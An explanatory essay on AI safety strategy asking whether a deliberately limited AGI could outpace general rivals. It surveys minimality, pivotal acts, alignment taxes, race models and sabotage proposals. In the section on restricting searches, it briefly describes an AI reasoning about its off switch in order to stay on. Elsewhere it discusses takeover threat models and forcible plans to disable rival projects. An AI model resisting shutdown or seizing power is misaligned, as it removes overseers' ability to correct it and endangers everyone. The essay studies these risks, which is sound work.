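# Can a Deliberately Limited AI Compete with Rivals Building General Systems?

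## The plan to build the least powerful AI that would suffice

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all kinds of intellectual work about as well as humans or better. Alignment means making such a system pursue what its developers intend. Some researchers expect that a powerful enough AGI with the wrong aims could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and that several groups will become able to build one at around the same time. If they are right, one careful developer does not make the world safe, because a careless one may build an AGI a few months later.

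One proposal is for the first careful developer to build an AI with only enough capability for one protective task, and use it to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. Alignment researchers call such a step a pivotal act, meaning an action that greatly raises the chance of a good outcome. A restrained developer gives its system only the capability its purpose needs, while a general rival scales up a general-purpose system without such a limit. The plan fails if a general rival builds a catastrophic AI before the restrained developer can prevent it, and both safety work and limiting capability take time.

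### The minimality principle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the best-known short statement of the idea, *Minimality principle* (2017). He starts from the premise that a slightly more powerful first AGI is also slightly more dangerous. He concludes that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that would keep the AGIs right behind it from destroying the world "six months later".

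Yudkowsky measures the danger of a plan by the thinking it demands of the AI, and gives little weight to how alarming its physical steps look. In one hypothetical plan, the AI designs a strange and powerful machine, but the work stays within a single branch of engineering. In another, the AI only talks to people, but has to persuade a dozen governments to sign a treaty. The treaty plan looks gentler, but it requires an AI that models human minds accurately and plans across politics, psychology and economics at once. Such an AI could use those abilities against its operators. The engineering plan may well be safer under the minimality principle.

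The same rule applies inside the system. If a class of thought is dangerous but occasionally necessary, the developer should design the system to use it as rarely as possible. Yudkowsky's example is a search for ways to reach a goal using strategies from every domain the AI knows about. In a minimal design, most routine operations would search within one domain. Searches across all domains would be rare and visible to the programmers, and operators would have to approve each one beforehand and check the result afterwards. Requiring a person at both steps makes the system safer but slower.

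### MIRI's chain of reasoning

MIRI set the principle inside a larger picture in December 2017, in the "strategic background" part of a fundraising post. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards: start from the outcome you want, ask what the likeliest way of getting it is, then ask the same about that, until you reach something people can do today. In shortened form the chain runs:

1. Humanity works out what a good long-run future is and brings it about.
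2. To do so without haste, it needs a stable period in which decision makers can gain knowledge and judgment.
3. Before that, somebody has to end the acute risk period, the time during which any group that builds a sufficiently powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe.
4. Ending it takes some new risk-mitigating technology.
5. The likeliest way to get that technology soon enough is a task-directed AGI, one that carries out bounded jobs for its operators, here a fairly small set of science and engineering jobs.
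6. Somebody therefore has to build a "minimal aligned AGI", with the bare minimum of capabilities for ending the acute risk period.
7. Two things would make that possible: (a) a well-run project with a technological edge, and (b) developers who understand the inside of their system.
8. For that, leading researchers have to steer early towards designs that people can understand and align.

MIRI wanted to end the acute risk period before anyone made major decisions about the future, because it expected people making irreversible choices under time pressure to make catastrophic mistakes. The limited AI would give people more time to make those decisions.

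*Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, corrects two misreadings of the list. The list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things had gone well, not MIRI's own plan to build an AGI, as some readers thought. MIRI's own research addressed step 8, and MIRI thought other routes were less likely but still worth some of the world's effort. "Minimal aligned" meant limiting the system's capabilities in addition to making alignment the top priority and over-engineering the system for safety. Some readers took it to mean "minimally aligned", as if a developer could do a little alignment work on a weak system and switch it on. A good plan should work, or fail safely, even if the system turns out much smarter than its builders intended. Limits help because every further capability has to be aligned and adds another place for something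 to go wrong.

This correction makes the race harder for a restrained developer, which cannot make up lost months by doing less alignment work on the grounds that its system is weak. It has to do the full safety work and also add the limits.

The chain depends on a race at step 7a. MIRI wrote that a suitable project needs a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety measures, but did not say how many months. The project also needs strong operational security, "research closure" (keeping its results to itself), trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, a security mindset, enough resources, and a high priority on alignment. Secrecy and security protect the lead, since a project whose methods are published or stolen helps others catch up. Other requirements can use up that lead. Bensinger later explained that by trustworthy command MIRI meant, among other things, that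 non-technical managers would not object if the technical leaders had to delete a code base or abort the project. In 2017 MIRI believed that no existing project met all the conditions.

Step 7b is also demanding. The developers must be able to account for what all the advanced computation in their system is doing, and may change the system only in ways that preserve this ability. MIRI did not think developers could add this at the end, because it expected most approaches to AGI to need "long, multi-year delays" before anyone could align them after the fact.

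In a later strategy update, MIRI (2024) reported less hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and set out to win an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), by members of MIRI's governance team, calls preventing superintelligence until people have dealt with the risks "the only acceptable solution". It also describes how developers now make AI, using automated training that sets hundreds of billions of numerical weights and leaves the deeper workings opaque to the people who ran it. That is close to the opposite of step 7b, so on MIRI's 2017 premises the long delays would apply. Still, MIRI's change of strategy does not show that a restrained developer must lose. Its pessimism rests largely on how hard it thinks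 alignment is, and someone who thinks alignment is easier could keep the 2017 plan and ask only how many months of delay it would involve.

### Three ways to limit a system

"Limited" can mean several things, and they have different effects on how long a system takes to build.

A developer can train a system for one domain. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter arguing for controllable "Tool AI" instead of AGI, gives the example of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level and does nothing else.

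A developer can also keep a system small. The same chapter mentions small language models, which can discuss a wide range of subjects but are neither autonomous nor very capable. Such systems are safe because they are weak, and Bensinger did not like to rely on that. A commenter had asked Bensinger about a developer who hasn't solved alignment and runs its system only at scales where it expects good behaviour. Bensinger answered that a developer who has to rely much on this with its first AGI is probably "in a really bad state". A system that doesn't try to solve problems its operators don't want solved is more promising than one that tries and fails only because it lacks the hardware.

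The remaining option is to restrict which searches the system runs, which is the limit Yudkowsky mostly had in mind. A search is any computation that looks through possible actions for one that reaches a goal. *Limited AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2017) summarizes the approach as "don't run the search". On Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* gives the example of an AI that someone suddenly connects to the internet. If its searches are restricted, the AI does nothing with the connection, because its programmers have not yet listed the internet as a domain it may think about. If the AI does look for ways online, and its operators rely on a disconnected computer and a metal cage that blocks radio signals, they are betting that they have thought of every route it might find. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* recommends keeping such barriers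 as a fallback, just as a nuclear plant has a containment shell although nobody plans for the core to melt.

Restricting an AI's searches is difficult in practice. An AI that searches in a general way for methods of fetching coffee will, if it is clever enough, also find that it cannot fetch coffee after someone has switched it off, and so begin to consider how to stay on. Programmers cannot simply forbid it to think about its off switch, because a good model of the world will tend to include the switch. Arbital calls this "a major open problem". Keeping domains apart is also difficult. As Yudkowsky points out, an AGI has no separate hand-built modules for cars and planes that a programmer could set to different strengths; its skill in both may come from the same general machinery.

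A single-domain or small system may need less data and computation than a general one, so a restrained developer might finish it early. People disagree about whether such a system could carry out a pivotal act, and some say no weak system could. The timing looks worse for restricted searches. If ability in one domain comes from general machinery, the restrained developer has to build much of what the general rival builds and then add the restrictions, so it would finish later unless the task needs much less capability than the rival is aiming for.

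### Alignment tax, limiting cost and lead

The alignment tax is the extra money, developers' time or computation needed to make a system aligned, or the performance lost by doing so. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system is as good as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With the maximum tax, alignment makes the system useless, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and none. According to the entry, the actual tax is probably somewhere in between.

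In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, divides the tax into lost performance, development effort, and the calendar time between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to deploy. Lost performance can be expressed as a monetary cost, using the computation needed to make up for it. If an aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model's single answer, it uses twice the computation, which is a tax of 100%.

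How much of this a developer can accept depends on what the system is for. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might drive customers away in a competitive market. An AI that does alignment research for its own developer has no customers to lose. If that work would cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise the figure to only 11%. Delay is a more serious problem, because if alignment falls behind capabilities, people have to slow or pause AI progress, which Leike considered a very hard coordination problem. A restrained developer is in much the same position. It wants its system for one job and does not have to sell it, so it can accept a slow and expensive system far more easily than one that arrives late.

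Limiting cost is the burden, beyond the alignment tax, of keeping a system from having or using certain capabilities. It includes the work of building the restrictions, the time people spend approving searches, and any performance lost because the system may not draw on other domains. A system with fewer capabilities leaves less to align, which lowers the alignment tax and partly offsets the limiting cost. MIRI expected this saving to be large because it expected extra capabilities to make alignment substantially harder. It gave reasons for this but no measurements.

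A lead is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. The required lead is the lead a restrained developer needs to finish its safety work and act before a general rival becomes dangerous. As a rough sum:

*required lead = months of alignment work + months of limiting work + months to carry out the pivotal act − months saved because the task needs less capability than a dangerous system has*

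Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment takes six months, adding the limits takes two, and carrying out the act takes three. If the developer can start one month early because its task is modest, it needs a lead of ten months. With a lead of eight, it fails however good its system is. If no system weaker than a dangerous one can do the job, the developer can't start early and needs a lead of eleven months.

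The sum includes only work that has to wait for the system, so preparation shortens it. *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a forum user's repost of a list of design rules from a Yudkowsky story, describes a fictional civilisation whose researchers think it unwise to build a limited AI just in case, but work out the theory in advance so that they could build one in a hurry.

### Performance, cost and date

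People who call a safe design "uncompetitive" may mean that it is weak, expensive or late. Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes these meanings in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, written for the research group AI Impacts. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its competitors or better, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if its makers can create it sooner or not much later.

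Which of these matters depends on how AI develops. In a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo calls FOOM, the field's slang for explosive self-improvement, once one project's AI reaches some level of performance, it improves so rapidly that whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo imagines two projects in this scenario. One is building a system twice as capable as the other's at half the price, but it loses because it needs 100 days longer.

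Under MIRI's plan, too, the limited system has to be good enough for only one task, and making it better than that gains nothing. It also has to be affordable, but Kokotajlo notes, when discussing another safety scheme, that a project on the verge of such power could probably attract a great deal of investment, or a government might nationalise it. Even if the system meets both requirements, it won't help if a rival's general system is already running.

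When an AI is finished matters much less in Kokotajlo's slower scenarios. In Gradual Economic Takeover, billions of AGI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, and nobody holds most of the power. Designs spread if they have the best mix of performance and cost, whether or not they arrived first. In Final Conflict, a few powerful factions compete for almost a decade, mostly through propaganda and shifting alliances, and the side with the most capable AI advisers wins. Kokotajlo suspects that an AI built to avoid large effects on the world would do badly in Final Conflict, because a world leader's adviser has to have large effects to be useful, though the same AI might do well enough in the gradual economy. Slower change would relieve the deadline pressure on a restrained developer, but could put it at a disadvantage in performance instead. It would also make the plan less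 useful, since a pivotal act assumes that one project can change everyone's situation with a single action.

AI Impacts' *Three Kinds of Competitiveness* separates performance, cost and date. In the replies to the forum copy, one commenter preferred to treat cost and date together as the difficulty of training a system, and another usually combined performance and cost into a single percentage of overhead. Kokotajlo kept all three separate, partly because cost and date may trade off against each other. Some safety schemes are already well specified but need enormous computation, while vaguer ones need less computation but a lot of slow, cautious testing. A restrained developer could easily be in the second group, with a system that costs less but arrives late.

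Kokotajlo also had second thoughts about the definition of date, which as first written concerns when a system *can* be built. If there are only a few major projects and all of them are fairly responsible, the design that could come first might go unused while "cooler heads" build a safer one. The safer design would be at a disadvantage for coming later, but it would not necessarily lose. The deadline therefore depends on how rivals behave as well as how fast they can go. Kokotajlo tentatively hoped for moderate date competition, slow enough to leave time for alignment but quick enough that AIs willing to sacrifice what humans value do not have decades to outcompete the rest.

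## Arguments about whether a limited system could be strong enough

A restrained developer can start early only if its protective task needs less capability than a dangerous system has. Yudkowsky proposed the minimality principle in 2017, but argued in 2022 that no task that easy would provide enough protection. He makes this argument in points 4 to 9 of *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone.

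### The capability floor

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Others catch up. Two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five more are able to. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. If the big developers all hold back, they postpone the deadline without removing it.
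2. An AI that is harmless because it is weak does not stop the others. A sponge is very safe too, Yudkowsky remarks, and building one leaves the next developer free to destroy the world six months later.
3. So somebody has to use an AI for a task large enough to stop everyone else. The least capability that could do this is a floor, and a system below it is no use for the purpose.
4. No AI above the floor is safe merely because it is weak.
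5. A developer can't get round this by giving the AI a skill that works only for the good task, because skills carry over to other tasks.
6. Therefore the developer has to run a system that could kill everyone, and design it so that it doesn't. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively keep it stable.

Yudkowsky uses burning all the GPUs in the world with tiny machines as a stand-in for the task, not as a recommendation. He thinks the real candidates are too extreme for anyone to discuss in politics, and offers GPU-burning as a slight overestimate of the power they would take. He sets a low standard for success: an AGI that did the job with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people would be good enough. The deadlines in the list range from six months to three years, and he doesn't calculate any of them.

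The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Part of Yudkowsky's evidence for it is that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and found none. Also, if people already knew how to stop every rival, they could do it now without AI. They can't, because the rivals don't want to stop and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. So the AI has to work out things its operators could not, and Yudkowsky thinks an AI that can do that for a task this size is too capable for weakness to keep it safe.

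The dilemma overlooks systems like AlphaGo, which finds moves its builders could not have found but is no danger to anyone. People may also be unable to do something only because it would take them ten years, in which case they need speed more than brilliance. Premise 4 therefore needs the more specific claim that stopping determined opponents all over the world is very unlike playing Go. Yudkowsky gives a reason to think so. A program can lose millions of practice games, but nobody could let an AI fail a million times at building molecular machines, let alone at burning all the GPUs. The AI would have to succeed at something very different from anything it had practised, which takes general ability.

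Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, disputes this. Christiano expects early powerful systems to be trained on smaller tasks with quick feedback, and then to combine those abilities in large projects that at first involve many people. If that is right, a developer might build a strong enough system from a collection of fairly narrow skills. The developer would still have to determine whether that collection was any safer than one general system.

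### Red cars and blue cars

Premise 5 rests on an example about driving. Nobody can build an AI that is able to drive red cars but not blue ones, because paint doesn't affect steering or braking and every good way of driving a red car also works on a blue one. Yudkowsky thinks that, similarly, the methods training finds most easily for solving the problems we want solved also solve problems we don't want the AI to solve. For example, an AI that can design machines to hunt down chips can probably also design machines to hunt down people.

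This shows that a developer can't confine a skill to one use, but a specialised system remains possible because one skill doesn't bring all the others with it. A program that can drive cars of every colour still can't do chemistry. However, the skills that would help with a pivotal act tend to be dangerous. Andrew Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), a critique by an AI safety researcher, lists ways to shut down other AGI projects by force: hacking into their computers, sending small robots to destroy their hardware, running mass media campaigns against them, and threatening any of these. Any version of those skills would almost certainly be useful against other targets too. Experiments can test how cleanly developers can remove one skill from a trained model, but a clean removal would not help if the task requires the dangerous skill.

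The distinction between a skill and its use also explains how Yudkowsky could recommend a minimal AGI while denying that a limited AI can be harmless. Restricting an AI's searches changes what it thinks about but leaves much of its ability to think about other things intact.

### What the floor does to the timetable

Limiting a system saves time only if the task requires less capability than the level at which a rival's general system becomes dangerous.

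Take the eleven months of work from the earlier invented example, and suppose that the best systems gain one point of capability a month and that *D* is 100 points. Then:

*required lead = 11 + (F − D) months*

If *F* is 94, the restrained developer can begin six months before it reaches the danger level, and needs a lead of five months. If *F* is 100, it needs the full eleven months. If *F* is 106, it needs seventeen, because its system has to become more capable than the level at which a rival's would be dangerous. The limits then save no time, though they may still be worth having for safety.

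Yudkowsky's premise 4 implies that *F* is at or above *D*, since a system that could do the task could also kill everyone. The two levels could plausibly be close together, because an AI that could stop every company and government from doing something they badly want to do would have much of what it needs to take over.

In an example from Arbital, a heavily restricted AI would transform the race but still be far above the danger level. Its programmers bar it from modelling human minds in any detail, but it can build molecular machines. They have it scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, which turns a six-month lead into 5,000 years of working time for the researchers. This requires no attack on a rival and no skill at manipulating people. But Yudkowsky treats the ability to build molecular machines as a clear sign that a system is dangerous.

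On the other side, a restrained developer has staff, money and perhaps a government behind it, while an AI trying to take over would have to overcome all of them, so the developer's system might need less capability. Measuring ability on a single scale may also be misleading. *D* describes a rival's general ability, and a specialised system could be far ahead in the one domain that matters while remaining poor at everything else. Both arguments leave the task unspecified, though, and until someone specifies it, a developer that counts on *F* being below *D* is relying on a gap it can't measure.

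### Whether anyone needs a single decisive act

Christiano shares much of Yudkowsky's alarm. He thinks there is a good chance that AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, and that AI might transform the world within years or even months of first having a large impact. They disagree about what a careful developer would have to do with its AI.

Christiano calls the notion of a pivotal act "misguided". He argues that aligned AI could advance alignment research, give people convincing demonstrations of the danger, and take up opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise have used to grow explosively. Each of these would lower the risk, and none would have to eliminate it alone. On this view, there is no single level of capability that a limited system must reach to be useful. A system that speeds up safety research by a fifth is worth having even if it doesn't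 stop anyone from building unaligned AI.

Christiano's position is stronger if AI becomes useful before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He expects AI to help by suggesting ideas and spotting problems with them well before it can double the pace of AI research, and to speed up alignment research greatly by the time it can. People could check much of this work, because in most fields verifying a result is far easier than producing it. Christiano also argues that before any AI could overpower humanity with molecular technology, as Yudkowsky fears, earlier systems would either have killed people in more mundane ways or have radically advanced human research.

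This does not end the race. The same assistance speeds up general rivals, as Christiano acknowledges, and a careful developer's discoveries do not protect anyone from a careless developer that ignores them. The useful stage may also be short. In the discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, one commenter expects AI to progress gradually until it can do research by itself, then jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it. Plans that use AI to build defences against AI depend on stopping before that jump, at a system that can do research but is not yet much more competent than people, and the commenter sees this as the hard part. A developer that could stop there would have to use up its lead while others went on.

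Christiano also objects on political grounds. Many pivotal acts require a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else, which the developer would then use for something modest such as restricting powerful computers. But the same power would let the developer dictate a new world order, and states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano argues that preferring this to ordinary policy work requires extreme confidence about how governments will behave, and thinks Yudkowsky underestimates both their response and the difficulty of a covert takeover. Yudkowsky could reply that ordinary policy is failing. Christiano partly agrees, calling a policy of not building powerful AI a difficult coordination problem of a kind that states have often failed to solve, but still gives it better odds than Yudkowsky gives to survival by any route.

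### What the intention does to the race

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch argues that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone has an AGI to carry it out. An organisation that spends years planning to shut down all its competitors by force has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions stop wanting to work with it. As it grows, its staff begin to suspect one another of not supporting the plan, and some leave and talk. If it ever gets a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to act before competitors can defend themselves, which is a bad state of mind for deciding whether the system is safe.

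Critch argues that competitors who learn of the plan would have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, and more reason to finish first. This could make the plan self-defeating for a restrained developer, who needs a lead to carry it out. Critch offers no data on how much rivals would speed up. The argument is a prediction about how institutions would behave, though not a far-fetched one.

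Critch accepts that humanity should have some means of disabling computers that run an out-of-control AI, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build them. A company will probably have surprising capabilities before it has AGI. It can show these to neutral, influential outsiders who hadn't believed in them, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

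In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak AI could change the world's course, but concludes that if any single actor would need dangerous power to do so, many actors should share the work. Critch's example is an "AI immune system", with a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that shut down machines running rogue AI. Several states and companies would each design, build or install a part.

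Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounds milder only because it is vaguer. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are. Another commenter pointed out that a pulse emitter would probably amount to a missile with a small warhead, so a false alarm about a computer in China or Russia would mean firing one into that country. These are fair objections to the example, but they are weaker against the claim that preparing openly with others frightens rivals less than preparing alone.

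A commenter replying to *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* granted that such intentions cause problems, but thought the question that mattered for strategy was how a unilateral act compares with the alternatives, since it may be far easier to carry out than a multilateral one. For the restrained developer, the choice is partly between the delay of building a system capable enough to act alone and the delay of getting others to agree to act together.

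### Smaller aims and short-lived victories

Some critics would drop the protective task. They think a minimal AGI should be meaningfully alignable and otherwise as harmless as possible, because its builders would learn things that help them make a stronger one later. They also doubt that the original plan would end well. The AI might fail to shut down in time, or the protective act might anger everyone so much that the race resumes with more hostility. The AI's creators might then use it again to protect themselves, and end up ruling by force because nobody regards them as legitimate.

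An AI that only has to be safe and instructive needs very little capability, perhaps so little that it could be built at any time. Its builders don't need to be first. But the people building general systems have to learn of their findings and use them before one of those systems goes catastrophically wrong. Yudkowsky's second premise fully applies here, because the safe system does nothing to stop a rival. Anyone who accepts this plan is relying on persuasion or regulation to provide enough time for the findings to be shared and used.

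The forum post *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* argues that even if a limited AI removed every rival, time pressure could return from inside the winning group. In its main scenario, people enhanced for greater intelligence build a limited AI that uploads them into computers, where no outside project can threaten them. They intend to think for as long as they like before launching a final, far more powerful AI. Then the most recently enhanced members notice that the process has changed their values. The others could discover this at any moment and vote to exclude them, so the changed members push for an early launch of a design that nobody has studied properly.

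Each detail of the scenario makes it less probable, but the post uses it only as a counterexample to the belief that a group with no rivals must have plenty of time. A simpler version needs no enhanced minds. If launching the final AI takes a two-thirds vote, and a faction has two thirds now but is losing supporters every year, it has a reason to launch while it still can. Winning the race would be worth less if the winners then raced each other, though this doesn't change how long a lead the restrained developer needs.

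### Restricted designs that do not have to win

Several proposals for limiting AI don't rely on the limited system to stop rivals. The system therefore doesn't need the minimum capability required to do that, but each proposal depends on another assumption about rivals.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", in which people build many systems that each do a bounded task, rather than one general agent with its own goals. Together, these systems could do everything a general agent might, at a superhuman level if needed. Some would develop new services, so AI research could speed itself up without any single system improving itself. Drexler expects services to come first and to leave people with little reason to want a general agent. He also expects that if someone builds a hostile one later, highly capable AI will already be working on the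 world's security.

Drexler's argument therefore depends on rivals either finding services good enough or building agents only late, when the world is well defended. If one general system turns out to be cheaper or quicker to build than a coordinated collection of services, rivals will again be under pressure to build it. Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* gives some reason to worry about this, because it argues that general methods using more computation keep outperforming the alternatives.

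*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes limiting an AI's agency rather than its intelligence. Their "Scientist AI" may be extremely intelligent, but it has no goals in the world and does not act to bring anything about. One part generates theories that would explain the available data. Another uses the theories to answer questions, and gives probabilities so that users can see how unsure it is. People could use it for research, including research on how to make more powerful AI safe. They could also use it as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an AI agent's proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

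A limited system used as a guardrail protects people only from agents whose operators install it. A careless developer of a general system might not bother, or might find that the guardrail slows its product down, so the design needs laws or strong incentives to get the most worrying developers to use it. Anyone with an excellent predictor can also ask it which action would best achieve some goal, and then take that action. Bengio and colleagues' system would therefore need protection from people who wanted to turn it into an agent.

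Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the long essay that includes the chapter on Tool AI, proposes limits that would apply to all developers, including rivals. Aguirre sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, wide generality and high intelligence, and would permit powerful tools that lack at least one of these. Governments would cap the computation used by an AI at 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. Controls on specialised chips would help enforce the caps, and developers of the most dangerous combinations would face strict legal liability.

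Under Aguirre's caps, a developer of limited AI competes only with other developers of limited AI, so it does not need a lead over an unrestricted one. The whole difficulty is then enforcing the caps. If one major power stays outside or cheats, the developers who obey them again face an unrestricted rival, and are probably slower. The caps may well be more achievable than a technical pivotal act, but they are a substitute for winning the race and give no evidence that a limited system could win it.

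### Whether the first mover decides the outcome

The plan for a pivotal act assumes that whoever gets there first can decide the outcome for everyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt this in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue against the view that nations should race for AGI because the winner will dominate the losers, but much of their argument also applies to a well-meaning developer.

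Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered capability levels. A country at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, a decisive advantage comes from being far ahead rather than from reaching a particular level first. Staying far ahead is hard if each further gain costs more than the last, while followers can train their own models on the leader's outputs or steal from the leader. AI companies generally rate at two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level would withstand a determined attack by a powerful state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the companies could not fix this in a few months.

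One counterargument is that an intelligence explosion, as in Kokotajlo's FOOM scenario, could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might happen, but argue that hasty development also makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have an advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sum up the incentives with payoffs. On the racers' view, two countries get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. After allowing for the risks, and for doubts about domination, they reduce the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for racing together to 1 each. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. On their numbers, however, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other side races (1 instead of 0). Their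 case therefore depends on a further claim, which they defend, that holding back makes the opponent less likely to race.

Doubts about a first-mover advantage both help and hurt the case for a restrained developer. If a small lead does not confer great power, a rival that builds a general system first has not automatically won, and the developer may get a second chance. But the developer planned to use its own small lead to stop everyone else, and that now looks much harder. The deadline also remains, because an AI that escapes control might kill people everywhere even if no country had the large advantage needed to dominate others. The restrained developer could be too weak to stop its rivals and still be exposed to their accidents.

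### Sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals have a reason to strike first because the state could lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and have them at its mercy. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

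States would begin with espionage, then covertly spoil training runs or bribe insiders, then attack cooling systems and power plants through computer networks, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think defenders have few good ways to protect themselves. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They have in mind a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and satellites could easily detect one that large.

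Rivals would give a restrained developer little credit for its good intentions. A rival government can't tell whether a system able to shut down every AI project in the world will do only that, and as Christiano points out, the same power could be used for much else. The developer might keep its project secret, but rivals would then be more alarmed if they discovered it. The developer would then need a lead long enough to repair damage from sabotage as well as do safety work, and a sufficiently determined state could make any lead too short.

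Premise 4 of Yudkowsky's argument depends on nobody being able to stop all the rivals without a very powerful AI. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, major states can already stop large AI projects, or at least set them back badly, with spies, hackers and missiles. No company could do this, but the premise may fail for states, which might not need any new AI to stop their rivals.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to slow AI down without permanently halting it. Algorithms and chips can improve without any one data centre, and if both improved enough, developers would no longer need huge, visible sites to go beyond today's systems. Yudkowsky makes the same point in his first premise. Sabotage is also dangerous. If AI projects became very good at resisting hackers, states could threaten them only with missiles, and a state that wrongly suspected a hidden training run might fire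 them. Deterrence also works only if every major state believes in it, and a state that had not understood the threat could blunder into a war.

While it lasted, a standoff of this kind could help a restrained developer more than a lead would, because it would also hold back rivals building general systems. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use inspections to tell threatening projects from ordinary AI services, possibly with AI inspectors that report whether a site is keeping to its declared limits and reveal nothing else. A developer whose system was truly limited could accept such inspections. Inspectors would have to be able to check the limits, which is easier for a small or single-domain system than for a general one with restricted searches. The developer would also have to give up any plan to shut down its rivals.

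## What formal models of AI races say about one developer's restraint

When one developer holds back, its rivals may slow down too, carry on as before, or speed up, depending on what each gains from being first and what each could lose. Economists and philosophers have built small mathematical models of AI races to study these responses. In the models, each developer does whatever best serves its own aims, given what the others do. If no developer could do better by changing only its own choice, the choices form a Nash equilibrium. The models help identify which assumptions lead to racing and which to restraint. Their results are not evidence of how dangerous AI is, because the modellers choose the level of danger themselves.

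### How much safety a lead can pay for

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model that many later modelling papers cite. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

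A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable the other is. Let *D* now stand for the gap in capability between them. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*. The follower compares two payoffs:

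- If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.
- If it overtakes, its own AI works with a probability of almost *s* − *D*, which is worth almost *s* − *D*.

Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. So a leader that wants to win can set its safety no higher than *D*/*e*.

With a gap of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader can maintain safety of only 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. The follower takes no precautions and still loses. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can maintain safety of 0.4, and the risk falls to 60%. Armstrong and colleagues give the same expression for the leader's safety. If the two capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 0.6, the average gap is 0.2, and their formula for average risk gives nearly the same results, 80% at full enmity and just over 60%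 at half.

Complete safety is viable for the leader only if *D* is at least as large as *e*, so in this model the required lead grows in proportion to how much the teams dislike each other's success. This supports Critch's objection to pivotal-act intentions, because a developer that frightens its rivals needs a longer lead. More competitors also increase the risk. With five teams instead of two, and everything else as in the first example, the average risk rises from 80% to 90%. With two teams, the risk would be only 70% if neither knew how capable either of them was, because neither would discover that its rival was close behind and cut precautions in response.

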